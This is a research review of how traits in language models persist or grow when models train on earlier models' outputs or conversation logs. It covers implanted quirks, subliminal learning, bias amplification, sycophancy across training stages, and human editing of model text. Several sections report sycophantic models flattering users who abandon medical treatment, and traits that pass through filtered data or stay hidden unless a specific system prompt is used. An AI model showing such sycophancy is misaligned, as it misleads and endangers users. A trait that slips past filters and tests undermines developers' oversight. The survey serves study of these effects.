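Roe and colleagues studied seven traits: sycophancy, hopelessness, misanthropy, bad advice that could harm the user, a superstitious faith in luck, a gushing mystical tone they call bliss, and pessimism about Nvidia's shares. For each trait, they first fine-tuned a model on a small set of model-written examples of it. That model then answered everyday requests for advice about work, health and life, and they trained the next model on its answers. In the main fine-tuning runs, every generation started from the same chat model, so only the answers could carry the trait forward.

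This is close to supervised fine-tuning on a log of conversations with one prompt and one reply. The main differences are that the datasets were tiny, with at most about 1,000 replies per generation, and that the researchers introduced the trait on purpose.

GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, rated each generation's answers to 12 questions on two scales from 1 to 100, one for the strength of the trait and one for coherence. Roe and colleagues counted a trait as growing if some generation from the fourth onward scored at least 15 points above the first model that had it.

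### Imitation rarely strengthens a trait

Under supervised fine-tuning, most traits persisted or faded, and the cases of growth depended on small details. In a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights, faith in luck grew when the researchers implanted it with 24 examples and used 30 or 40 replies per generation. With 26 examples, the trait faded almost to nothing by the sixth generation. Larger datasets made traits more likely to persist, but not more likely to grow. Bliss held steady with 250 or 1,000 replies per generation, and in one set of runs it lasted 20 generations.

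Roe and colleagues then used new random seeds to repeat configurations in which a trait had grown. When they kept the original first model, the trait grew again in 43 of 170 runs, 36 of which involved hopelessness. When they also retrained the first model, the trait grew in only one of 170. The second figure may understate how often traits grow, because retraining often failed to implant the trait. For hopelessness, increasing the number of examples from 14 to 16 could turn a faint trait into a strong one.

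They also had models write free-form documents instead of chat replies, to imitate pre-training on web text. Traits grew in 12 of 270 runs.

When a quirk grew, it usually also damaged the text. The model with the highest luck score wrote little except emojis, and models with the hopelessness quirk repeated the same apology. A developer would notice that quickly. Sycophancy was more worrying because, in the few runs where it grew, the replies stayed fluent while praising users for stopping their medication or replacing surgery with essential oils.

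### Preference training can strengthen it reliably

For preference training, Roe and colleagues built pairs of replies in which the preferred reply came from the latest model and the rejected one from the original model. In each generation, they trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 40 to 160 pairs, starting from the previous generation's weights.

Luck and bliss now grew across a wide range of settings, and in some runs they reached an extreme. Misanthropy grew moderately, and harmful advice barely grew. Coherence scores mostly stayed high, although sentences became much shorter. When each generation restarted from the original model, quirks grew only with a large dataset and a constant learning rate, and even then the scores stopped rising after the second generation.

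Carrying over the weights isn't enough by itself. Under supervised fine-tuning, hopelessness behaved much the same whether the weights carried over or not, and continued training on documents produced no growth. (Gu and colleagues, who found that continuing did far more damage to variety than restarting, measured something else.)

In supervised fine-tuning, the training replies show a trait at the previous model's strength. A model restarted from the original can copy that strength or fall short of it. A model that continues from the previous one already has the trait at that strength, so on average it learns nothing new from its own replies.

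Preference pairs instead contrast replies of strength r with replies of strength zero. If one round of training adds a fraction s of that contrast, then

rₜ = (1 + s) rₜ₋₁ when training continues from the previous weights

rₜ = s rₜ₋₁ when training restarts from the original model

With s = 0.5, five rounds make the trait 7.6 times as strong in the first case and leave about 3% of it in the second. More intensive training raises s, and if s exceeds 1, the trait would grow even in a restarted model. This is a simplification, but it fits the pattern of results, including the exception.

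The researchers assumed that users always prefer the newest model's reply and did not collect any actual choices. In a real log, a trait grows only if the replies people pick tend to have it (the covariance condition). When a user regenerates an answer, both replies also come from the same model, so the pair has no built-in contrast between old and new. A test that shows users two versions of a chatbot is closer to this experiment, in which the trait still grew when the rejected replies came from a model two generations back instead of from the original.

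Sycophancy is the trait one would most expect users to reward, but Roe and colleagues did not include it among the four traits they tested with preference training. Their results show that repeated preference updates can amplify a trait, but don't show how much user votes would amplify sycophancy.

### Political bias in GPT-2

An earlier study, *Bias Amplification* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), found growth without preference training. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on 1,518 American political news articles, split equally among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. The model then wrote its own version of each article by continuing successive 64-token blocks of the original, and the next generation trained on those versions. A classifier labeled the political leaning of every article.

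After training on the balanced human articles, the first model wrote right-leaning articles 53.7% of the time. This share rose to 67.6% by the sixth generation and then levelled off. The centrist share stayed near 35%, so the additional right-leaning articles mainly replaced left-leaning ones.

Several differences could explain why Wang and colleagues found growth where Roe and colleagues mostly did not. One is that GPT-2 leaned right before the experiment began. Before any tuning, 46.8% of the articles it wrote from the same balanced prompts were right-leaning and 47.9% were centrist. A bias already in the base model can reinforce the bias in the training data, whereas most of the implanted traits were new to the models that received them. Roe and colleagues cite a proof by Ren and colleagues that repeated training amplifies biases a model starts with. But their own models were already somewhat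 sycophantic, scoring about 20 out of 100 before any training, and sycophancy still rarely grew under supervised fine-tuning.

How a model picks words also matters. Wang and colleagues generated text deterministically, which can turn a slight leaning into a near-constant one, as a very low temperature can. The text had also become largely incoherent by the tenth generation. Because the classifier was trained on real news, some of the measured shift may reflect how it labels garbled prose. No experiment has separated these explanations.

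Keeping a random 10% of the real articles in each round's training data prevented the rise, leaving 41.9% right-leaning articles at the tenth generation. Accumulating all the earlier data gave 42.7%. In a second experiment, where the human articles were all centrist, the centrist share still rose from 72.9% to 88.2% with 10% of them retained. Wang and colleagues count this as bias amplification that persists despite the retained articles. It could also be read as the model getting closer to its human data. On either reading, retaining human articles can't prevent drift toward a leaning that those articles share.

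Wang and colleagues argue that growing bias and falling quality have separate causes. They examined 9,216 output neurons across several layers of GPT-2. Weight changes tracked bias in 3,243 of these neurons and text quality in 1,033, with 389 in both groups. Two unrelated groups of those sizes would share about 364 neurons by chance, so the overlap doesn't suggest a common mechanism.

*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) also found that when models were trained repeatedly on synthetic text, gender bias generally rose before scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, dropped significantly. The models predicted people's occupations from their biographies, and a measure of unequal treatment by gender reached 14 to 20, depending on how the text was generated, compared with about 11 to 13 for models that kept training on human text.

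### Traits that survive a filter

In the experiments so far, the training text could display the trait openly. But a student model can also acquire a teacher model's trait from data with no visible sign of it, an effect called subliminal learning that Cloud and colleagues described in 2025. Deleting every reply that shows a quirk therefore may not stop it.

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the main experiment, in which a teacher model receives a hidden instruction to love cats. The teacher then continues lists of random three-digit numbers, and a filter discards any answer containing anything but numbers and separators. The student, which never sees the instruction, trains on about 10,000 of the remaining lists. When asked for its favourite animal, it may choose cats. Cloud and colleagues found similar transfer through code and written-out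 reasoning.

The effect is less mysterious if teacher and student start from the same weights. Suppose that learning the trait changed the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. For some input, such as a list of numbers, let J describe how the output responds to small changes in the weights. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about JΔ. One small training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the step size. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's change is

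Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The result can't be negative, whatever the input. A student trained to match the teacher's numbers tends to pick up part of the weight change that made the teacher express a love of cats. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem of this kind for students that share the teacher's starting weights. The theorem doesn't predict how large the effect will be, and it gives no guarantee if the student and teacher start from different weights.

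### How much the starting model matters

Early tests mostly found no transfer between different models. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), students trained on numbers generated by a model from another family showed no transfer. A Qwen student named cats 2.0% of the time before training on an OLMo teacher's numbers and 1.2% after.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that transfer across models does occur, but is usually much weaker. They used Pythia, a family of small research models that includes versions with different starting weights and data orders. They counted how often a student preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did, and in those cases measured how far its preference exceeded that of its own control.

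| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

The largest cross-model effects in Pythia often appeared only after training long enough to damage the student's general language ability, so they may overstate what happens in practice. Tang and colleagues also replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers that matched only how often the teacher used each number. Training on these random lists still produced 40–92% of the effect in Pythia, so much of the signal can lie in number frequencies that no reader would notice.

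The training method also affects transfer. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on whose size depends on its rank. In one series with a Qwen model, a preference for wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% at rank 32 but only to 22.0% at rank 256. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, and they conclude that it is an artifact of LoRA. But Tang and colleagues got transfer in a small Pythia model while training all the weights, so it is still unclear whether a large provider's fine-tuning would produce it.

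The rank-32 student's preference for wolves also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. The preference fell from 50.4% to 19.9% when Nief and colleagues replaced the prompt with one that introduced the model as ChatGPT.

### From number lists to chat replies

Number lists are very different from conversation logs, but two experiments used ordinary text. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a Qwen teacher that had become very good at counting letters answered unrelated everyday instructions. A student from the same base model got better at counting letters after training on those answers, though it remained far below the teacher's 97.6% accuracy. A student from a different model family, Nemotron, scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control.

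In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) altered two teachers' internal activity and trained students only on the teachers' benign outputs. They then tested both on 100 prompts from a benchmark of harmful requests. The students reproduced up to 32% of the altered behaviour with Llama-2 and up to 61% with Qwen2.5.

These studies cover a single generation, but in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) followed a trait through ten. They taught three copies of a Qwen model to prefer owls, then trained each new generation from the same base model on only filtered number lists from the previous generation. Owls appeared in 100% of the teachers' answers about animals, 55.6% of the first generation's and 21.1% of the tenth's. The untouched base model never mentioned owls in 300 answers.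 The team had chosen two of the three teachers partly because most of their output passed the filter, so the rate of decline may not be typical.

Without the system prompt used in training, the tenth-generation models never mentioned owls. Yet Vo and colleagues found that the models' internal activity had still shifted in the same direction as the teachers' activity did when they were trained on owls. When they added the tenth-generation models' shift to the base model's activity, the base model mentioned owls in 19% of its answers without the prompt. A developer who tests a new chatbot under a system prompt other than the one used in training could therefore miss a trait that remains in the weights.

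Transfer through conversation logs is strongest when the model that wrote the replies and the model trained on them share a starting model, as happens when a company fine-tunes several versions of a chatbot from one base. Filtering out favourite words, such as OpenAI's creature words, removes the visible examples but may leave other features of the replies that carry the habit. Moving to a newly pre-trained base should weaken this hidden transfer, but any model can still learn a quirk from replies that display it openly.

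Preference data can pass on hidden traits even between different base models. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports tests of a method that picks out certain pairs from an ordinary preference dataset. It scores each pair by how much an instruction to show the trait changes a model's preference for the chosen reply over the rejected one:

w = [log p(y⁺|x, s) − log p(y⁻|x, s)] − [log p(y⁺|x) − log p(y⁻|x)]

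Here, s is the instruction, such as one to be sycophantic. Training on pairs selected by this score made every student model tested more sycophantic, while training on a random subset of the same data had less effect. The selection in this experiment was deliberate, but in conversation logs users' choices also determine which reply in a pair counts as preferred. If those choices happened to favour the same replies, a search for openly flattering wording might not reveal the pattern.

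### Where sycophancy enters training

Two studies from late 2026 found that much of the sycophancy in language models is present before preference training. This might be surprising if repeated preference training is the main way to strengthen a trait.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of models from five families on multiple-choice questions. They separated two behaviours that other studies often combine: deferring to a claim in the prompt, such as "I think the answer is B", and giving up an answer when the user objects.

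Deference was measured by how much a claim reduced the model's preference for its own answer over the suggested one, in log-odds. This is a better measure than counting changed answers, because a more confident model can be influenced just as much without changing its answer. Every base model already deferred to claims, and deferred more to a professor than to an unreliable stranger. Fine-tuning mostly preserved how models ranked such sources.

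The tendency to give in to objections arose later, during fine-tuning. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the three base models that could be tested mostly kept their answers. Every fine-tuned model gave in more often than its base at the same level of certainty. Tülu 3 models gave in most often right after supervised fine-tuning, and preference training reduced the tendency. In OLMo 2, the tendency increased at each stage. The effect of preference training thus depends on the developer's data and method.

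Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three sycophancy benchmarks on each training stage of three open models. One benchmark covers requests for personal advice and measures, among other things, whether a model validates users or accepts doubtful premises. The percentages of sycophantic responses were:

| Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
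|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 (3 billion weights) | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| OLMo 3 (7 billion) | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Tülu 3 (8 billion) | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Across all three benchmarks, preference training raised sycophancy in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. On a benchmark that challenged correct answers with increasingly forceful rebuttals, all three base models gave in more often than their supervised versions. This differs from what Yao and colleagues found, but they used one bare objection, which is a weaker test than a series of arguments and citations.

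Yang and colleagues also located a direction in each model's internal activity that corresponds to sycophancy and measured how strongly training examples activated it. Supervised and preference data had broadly similar averages, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many supervised examples as preference examples, and the four highest-scoring datasets in every family came from the supervised stage. Preference data still pushed models toward sycophancy, since preferred replies scored higher than rejected ones in all three families.

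Yang and colleagues report that frontier models generated a sizable portion of the supervised data, and those models had already gone through preference training. User or rater preferences could therefore have made an earlier model sycophantic, and supervised fine-tuning on its replies could then have made the next model sycophantic too. Developers who train models on earlier models' conversation logs could inherit these effects in the same way, even if they did no preference training themselves.

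The evidence doesn't show how much of the sycophancy came from that source. As a first check, Yang and colleagues scored human-written Reddit answers, which activated the sycophancy direction less than either the supervised or the preference data. But Reddit answers also differ from chatbot replies in tone, format and many other ways. A cleaner test would fine-tune the same base model on human and model answers to the same requests, then compare how often each version responds sycophantically.

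## Studies of what human editing leaves of the model's text

If a model's replies pass on its habits, a developer could have people correct the replies before training on them. The corrected text counts as fresh data only if the corrections remove the model's influence. Studies of edited text suggest that corrections usually remove only part of that influence, depending on how heavily people edit and whether they notice the model's habits.

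### Corrected machine translations

The longest-running evidence comes from translators, who corrected machine drafts well before chatbots existed. *Post-editese* (Toral, 2019) compared human translations with raw machine translations and with machine drafts that translators had corrected. It covered news and subtitles in five translation directions.

One measure was lexical variety, the number of different words divided by the total number of words. This table shows how far each version fell below the human translation:

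| Texts | Raw machine output | After human editing |
|---|---|---|
| German to English, news | −2.9% | −2.1% |
| English to German, news | −3.6% | −1.8% |
| Spanish to German, news | −5.9% | −1.3% |
| English to German, subtitles | −10.9% | −3.9% |
| English to French, subtitles | −6.0% | −1.2% |
| Chinese to English, news | −7.0% | −4.8% |

In the first five rows, editing closed between 30% and 81% of the gap. This share can't be calculated for the last row because the editors corrected drafts from a weaker system than the one that produced the raw output.

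Toral's explanation is that translation systems tend to produce the wordings that were most common in their training data, and that a draft primes the editor to accept them. For the subtitles, neural systems produced better translations than older statistical systems, but their drafts had a less varied vocabulary, and so did the edited versions. A better draft can therefore leave more of the system's typical word choices in the final text.

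Editing doesn't always move a text towards human writing. Toral also measured lexical density, the share of words that are nouns, verbs, adjectives or adverbs. Edited translations scored below human ones in all six comparisons and below the raw machine output in three.

Some of the comparisons have flaws. Professionals edited the machine-translated subtitles, but volunteers may have done the human translations. In the first three rows, the human translators worked from a Czech original, while the machines worked from a translation of it. The Chinese news texts have neither problem, and the edited version's vocabulary was still 4.8% less varied than the human translation's.

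Other researchers have found weaker or less consistent traces. Toral reports that in *Translationese and Post-editese* (Daems, De Clercq and Macken, 2017), neither translation students nor a classifier could reliably tell edited machine translations from human ones. Castilho, Resende and Mitkov (2019), in *What Influences the Features of Post-editese?*, found traces mainly in lightly edited texts and in certain subject areas. Volkart and Bouillon (2023), in *Are post-editese features really universal?*, tested four proposed signs of editing and found that they varied greatly with the language pair and the translation system.

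That last result is evidence against a universal signature of edited text, but it gives little reassurance to a developer who trains on edited logs. The developer is concerned with whether one particular model's habits survive editing, and those habits would naturally differ from one model to another.

### Editing towards one's own style

People editing a personal letter can change anything, unlike translators, who have to stay close to a source text. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) studied 81 people who edited model drafts to sound like their own writing. Each participant chose six kinds of personal writing, such as wedding vows, apologies and letters of condolence. They wrote two of the texts alone. For the other four, they listed the main points, then edited a draft that OpenAI's o4-mini wrote from those points.

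To compare styles, the researchers used LUAR, a model that converts a text into a list of numbers so that texts by the same author get similar lists. The similarity of two lists a and b is

a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

which equals 1 when they point in the same direction. As a check, the researchers gave LUAR one of each participant's unassisted texts and had it look for the same person's other text among 81 candidates. It ranked the right one first 45% of the time, compared with about 1% for guessing.

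Editing made the drafts more like the participants' own writing. On tasks where participants cared most about their own style, estimated similarity to their unassisted writing rose from 0.51 to 0.56, while similarity to model-written text fell from 0.73 to 0.69. The edited texts were still clearly closer to the model's style than to the participants' own.

Baumler and colleagues then compared texts by different people, reporting effect sizes as differences between average similarities in units of standard deviation. Edited texts were more alike than unassisted ones (an effect size of 1.42) but less alike than raw model drafts (−0.69). An edited text was also closer to other people's edited texts than to its editor's own unassisted writing (1.14). Participants did different tasks unassisted than they did when editing, so these figures may understate how well they recovered their own style.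 A second style model gave results in the same direction.

Each person's edits moved a text more towards their own writing than towards other people's, but everyone left the same parts of the model's style in place. If a developer trained on replies that many users had edited, each person's edits would appear in a few examples and the remaining model style in nearly all of them, so training would probably reinforce that style most.

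Participants removed some of the model's quirks much more often than others. They removed only 23% of the 254 em dashes in the drafts, although many people now associate them with chatbots. Words such as "exploring", "guiding" and "understanding" were far more common in the model's text than in unassisted writing. Each appeared about 15 to 30 times in the drafts, and participants deleted only two instances of each. But they used five times as many contractions as the model did.

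More care might not have helped, because participants didn't seem to notice the difference. They rated their edited texts just as representative of their style as the ones they had written alone, and 58 of the 81 said they would prefer to edit a model's draft for such writing in future.

Some of what people contributed was also errors that developers tend to clean up. One participant added two lines with a typo and no spaces after some commas, which raised the text's similarity to that person's own writing from 0.57 to 0.80. With the errors corrected, the similarity was 0.70.

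### What professional editors change

Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, hired 18 professional writers with formal training to edit 1,057 paragraphs of fiction and non-fiction by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. The writers made 8,035 edits, or about eight per 205-word paragraph, and categorized each by the problem it fixed. The most common problems were awkward wording (28%), poor sentence structure (20%), unnecessary explanation (18%) and clichés (17%). The proportions were similar for all three models.

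About 74% of the edits replaced a passage, 18% deleted one and 8% inserted something. Roughly 70% of the edits other than deletions kept the original meaning. The writers mostly changed the wording, so much of the content still came from the model.

Chakrabarty and colleagues looked for grammatical patterns that were more common in the models' paragraphs than in published human ones, and found that the writers also left many of these in place. The writers edited phrases built like "a sense of wonder and" 54% of the time, but those built like "the weight of past grievances" only 27%.

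Different editors kept different parts of the same text. Three writers who edited the same 50 paragraphs averaged 9.4, 6.0 and 6.3 edits per paragraph, and the passages they chose overlapped only partly. Chakrabarty and colleagues see this disagreement as helpful because it keeps the edited versions from all becoming alike.

Heavy human editing can keep detection software from recognising machine-written text. For *Beemo* (Artemova, Lucas and colleagues, 2024), 25 experienced editors corrected 2,187 replies from ten open models. The guidelines recommended changing 20% to 40% of each reply, but the editors changed 70% on average, and detectors often failed to identify the edited replies as machine-written. Replies edited by other language models were unlikely to pass as human.

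However, text that evades a detector can still differ from what a person would have written. The editors reported that they kept the core content of the replies even when they edited heavily. The collection also includes a human answer to every prompt, so we can measure how much editing reduced the excessive length typical of model replies. Human answers averaged 153 tokens, the models' replies 216 and the edited versions 184, so the editors removed about half of the extra length. For factual questions with no source text supplied, they removed about 60% of it, but the edited answers were still more than 40% longer than the human ones.

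Who writes the first draft also matters. In token-level editing, a model changes a few words of a human document, so the process starts with fresh data. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, found that simple style measures distinguished model-edited human text from fully machine-written text much better than from untouched human text.

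### What a five-word edit teaches

Whether the leftover model text does any harm depends on how the developer trains on the edit. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) analyses three options. The developer can train the model to reproduce the edited reply, train it to prefer the edited reply to the original draft, or use the edit to measure how much correction the draft needed.

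Suppose a chatbot writes a 100-word email that opens with a compliment to the recipient. The user changes five words further down, for example "utilise" to "use", and keeps the compliment.

If the edited email becomes a training target, the new model learns to produce all 100 words, 95 of which the old model wrote. A new model that starts from the base model learns the compliment along with the user's five words, while one that starts from the old model's weights already tends to write such compliments.

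In Bakshi and Chakraborty's formula for mixtures of human and model text, a model-written share of 95% would eventually make the error about ten times the first model's. But the formula treats the human text as a random sample, whereas users change the words they dislike, so their 5% should limit the error more than the formula predicts. A developer could also compare the text before and after editing and compute the loss only on the changed words.

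In a preference pair, the edited email is y⁺ and the draft is y⁻. Training widens the gap between their log-probabilities, which is a sum over positions in the text:

log p(y⁺|x) − log p(y⁻|x) = Σ [ log p(y⁺ₜ | x, y⁺₁ … y⁺ₜ₋₁) − log p(y⁻ₜ | x, y⁻₁ … y⁻ₜ₋₁) ]

The compliment comes before the first edit, so its words and their context are the same in both versions, and its terms cancel exactly. Unchanged words after an edit follow slightly different text, so their terms cancel only approximately. The model therefore learns to prefer "use" to "utilise" but learns almost nothing about compliments.

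Meta's annotators have rewritten model replies to produce pairs, each containing the original reply and the edited version. If the editor leaves a quirk in place, it appears in both versions, so training on the pair doesn't reinforce it. This is an advantage over ordinary votes, which can spread a quirk by accident. But the pair can't remove that quirk either.

If the developer uses the amount of editing as a penalty, the email's penalty is 5/100 = 0.05. A reward model learns to predict this penalty, and the developer uses it to train the chatbot to write replies that should need little editing. The number doesn't show which five words the user replaced or what the user wrote instead. The method is therefore a form of selection, and it adds no human wording to the training data.

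Misra and colleagues also prove a result that bears on repeated rounds. Suppose that, whatever the draft, the user has at least a probability γ of turning it into the ideal reply, and that users' edits follow a certain balance condition. Then

distance(edited replies, ideal) ≤ (1 − γ) × distance(drafts, ideal)

where distance measures how much two sets of probabilities over replies differ. If each generation learned the edited replies exactly, the distance would shrink by at least this factor every round. With γ = 0.1, at most 35% of it would remain after ten generations.

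"Ideal" has a narrow meaning here, however. In this theory, the ideal probability of a reply y with expected editing cost c is proportional to

p₀(y|x) · exp(−c/β)

where p₀ is the original model and β is a constant. Two replies with the same cost keep the relative frequencies they had in the original model. A habit that users never bother to edit, as with most of the em dashes in the letters, therefore counts as no fault at all, and repeated editing would not remove it.

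### Whether models improve when they learn from edits

Chakrabarty and colleagues first tested prompting by giving models examples of the writers' edits and having them find and rewrite weak passages in their own paragraphs. Twelve of the writers then ranked three versions of each paragraph without knowing which was which. The writer-edited versions had an average rank of 1.5, the model-edited versions 2.0 and the unedited versions 2.5. Models did no better when given the exact passages a writer had marked, so the weakness was in rewriting passages rather than in finding them.

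In a follow-up, *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025), the same team fine-tuned GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 on 1,000 paragraphs with their edits, and trained reward models on the same data to score writing quality. For each new draft, a fine-tuned model produced 20 edited versions, and the researchers discarded any that the reward model scored below the draft. Nine professional writers gave the highest-scoring version an average rank of 1.58 (1 is best), a randomly chosen one 2.09 and the original draft 2.26. Much of the improvement came from choosing among many attempts, since a random edit ranked only slightly better than the original draft.

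The best reward model picked the better of two texts 74% of the time, averaged over five datasets. Part of that success came from recognising machine text, since it was almost perfect on a dataset that paired human with AI writing, and so was a commercial AI detector. On pairs of AI replies that ordinary users had voted on, its accuracy was 51%, about the same as guessing, and no other system exceeded 60%. Those votes may be noisy, but the result also suggests that training a chatbot on professional edits would push its writing in a different direction from training it on users' votes.

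In both studies, the models learned to revise a finished draft. Neither tested whether training on edits leads a chatbot to write better first drafts, which matters more when each new model trains on text that earlier models wrote.

Misra and colleagues did test this, although with simulated users. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion weights, wrote summaries and emails, and a larger language model edited them to suit a hidden list of preferences, such as "structured" or "with emojis". One version of the simulated user edited for the whole list, and another for only part of it each time. The researchers trained models on these edits and then measured how many further edits the full-list user made to 200 new replies, as a fraction of reply length. Lower numbers are better:

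| Training method | Summaries, full edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, full edits | Emails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Edited reply as target | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Edited reply preferred to draft | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both losses combined | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing among the trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

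For summaries, training a model to imitate the edited reply worked well with full edits but hardly at all with partial ones. This fits the theory, because a model that imitates half-corrected replies learns to write them. A preference pair contains both the original and the edited reply, so a model can learn the direction of the correction and go further than the user did. Yet when the edits were complete, preference training made summaries worse than they were with no training. Models trained on pairs also tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, so the researchers had to trim their output.

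Combining both losses was far better for summaries but gave no improvement for emails with partial edits. In the last row, the developer keeps all the trained models and gradually favours whichever needs the fewest edits. This method was never the best but never far behind it. The researchers analysed the cost-based method mathematically but did not run it.

The simulated edits were much larger than five words in 100. Without training, they amounted to 95% of a summary's length, because the hidden preferences often required a different format. The simulated user also applied its preferences to every reply, whereas a real person may accept a flawed answer or give up on it. The researchers measured only the amount of editing, so a model could score well while giving everyone very similar answers.

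### Edits that never reach the log

All three uses require a record of the edit. Misra and colleagues have in mind writing assistants and coding tools, where the user keeps working on the draft in a document and the software can compare versions. With an ordinary chatbot, people can copy a reply into an email or a text editor and change it there, and the log keeps only the unedited reply. No one seems to have published a measurement of how often chatbot users edit a reply inside the log.

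This is a particular problem for the cost-based method, which records a cost of zero for a reply that the user rewrote completely in another program, the same as for one that needed no changes or one that the user abandoned. Some edits do reach the log when people paste a revised version back and ask for more help. A developer could compare that version with the earlier reply to recover the changes, but only for people who came back.

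The studies also left out many unedited texts. Baumler and colleagues excluded anyone who never changed a draft, and Artemova and colleagues discarded replies that needed no changes or too many. Their results describe text that someone chose to edit, so the average reply in a log probably contains more of the model's own wording than the texts they studied.

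## Experiments that train on recorded conversations

Most researchers who train on real conversations want to know whether the new model answers better, not what would happen if they repeated the process ten times. Their results depend heavily on what they do with the old model's replies. They can train the new model to imitate all of them, keep the ones users seemed to like, rewrite the ones users complained about, or replace the replies with new ones.

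In *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (2019), Hancock, Bordes and colleagues trained a small-talk chatbot to imitate the people it talked with. The bot estimated from each message whether the person was satisfied. If so, the message became a training target, and the bot's own reply served only as context. If not, the bot asked what it should have said and later learned to predict the answer. It picked its replies from a list of human ones, and the researchers measured how often it ranked the right reply first among 20.

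After training on 20,000 messages between humans, the bot scored 30.3%. Adding 60,000 messages that people had sent to the bot and 60,000 answers to its question raised the score to 39.7%. When the researchers instead added about 33,000 of the bot's own replies, the score fell to 19.3%. Keeping only the replies that seemed to satisfy people raised it only to 22.7%.

This approach suits small talk, where both sides play the same role. Someone who asks an assistant for a cover letter doesn't write one in the next message, so a developer can't use that message as an example of a good answer. Later researchers therefore had to decide what to do with the chatbot's replies.

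### Imitating every reply

The simplest approach is to fine-tune on the log unchanged. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama-2 base model, which has 7 billion weights, on the WildChat conversations collected up to July 2023, in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the replies. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers out of 10, the fine-tuned model scored 6.35. Llama-2 Chat, Meta's own chatbot built on the same base, scored 6.26, Vicuna 6.13 and GPT-3.5 7.94. The fine-tuned model did better than Llama-2 Chat on opening questions but worse on follow-ups.

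Llama-2 had a lot of room to improve because it was not yet a chatbot and the models in the log were much stronger. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) tried the same thing with Qwen3-4B, which was already a capable chatbot. They used WildFeedback, a selection of WildChat conversations in which users reacted to the replies. Qwen's score fell from 37.9% to 18.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge model prefers a chatbot's replies to a reference model's. Its scores for following instructions, knowledge, creative writing, and coding and mathematics also fell.

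Kleine Buening and colleagues note that some of the logged replies came from older models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, and that users showed some dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations. A company that trains its next chatbot on the previous one's log is probably closer to this case than to Llama-2's, since the previous chatbot is usually weaker.

### Keeping the replies users seemed to like

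*Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (Pang, Roller and colleagues, 2023) used a log of 3.1 million replies by BlenderBot, a social chatbot from Meta. The researchers trained a small classifier to predict how the user would react to a reply, for example whether the user would answer at all. BlenderBot then wrote 20 candidate replies, and the classifier chose one. Crowdworkers compared the chosen replies with BlenderBot's ordinary ones, and GPT-3.5 checked them for unwanted behaviour.

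In this table, the lead is the percentage of comparisons that the chosen reply won minus the percentage it lost.

| What the classifier predicted | Lead | Controversial | Unfriendly | Seeking information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BlenderBot replies | – | 17.0% | 9.0% | 32.5% |
| Nothing (most probable reply chosen) | +3.0 | 16.0% | 7.0% | 43.0% |
| User answers at all | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% | 47.5% |
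| User writes at least 20 words | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% | 46.0% |
| User writes at least 5 words, not negative | +8.5 | 13.0% | 6.0% | 60.0% |
| User writes at least 5 words, joyful | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% | 49.0% |

Choosing replies that a classifier predicted would keep the conversation going did not improve them and made them considerably more controversial, perhaps because people find it hard to leave a provocation unanswered. This is an example of the covariance condition from the theory of selection, since controversy was correlated with the behaviour that the classifier rewarded, even though users didn't ask for it. Choosing replies by predicted joy halved the controversy. Every signal also produced more requests for information, but so did choosing the most probable of 20 replies, so the signals account for only part of that increase.

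The classifier only picked among BlenderBot's replies, so BlenderBot did not change in this experiment. Training the next model on those picks would make the side effects part of that model. Pang and colleagues did not try this, but they suggest that redeploying an improved model could also correct the side effects, because users might react badly to a bot that asks too many questions.

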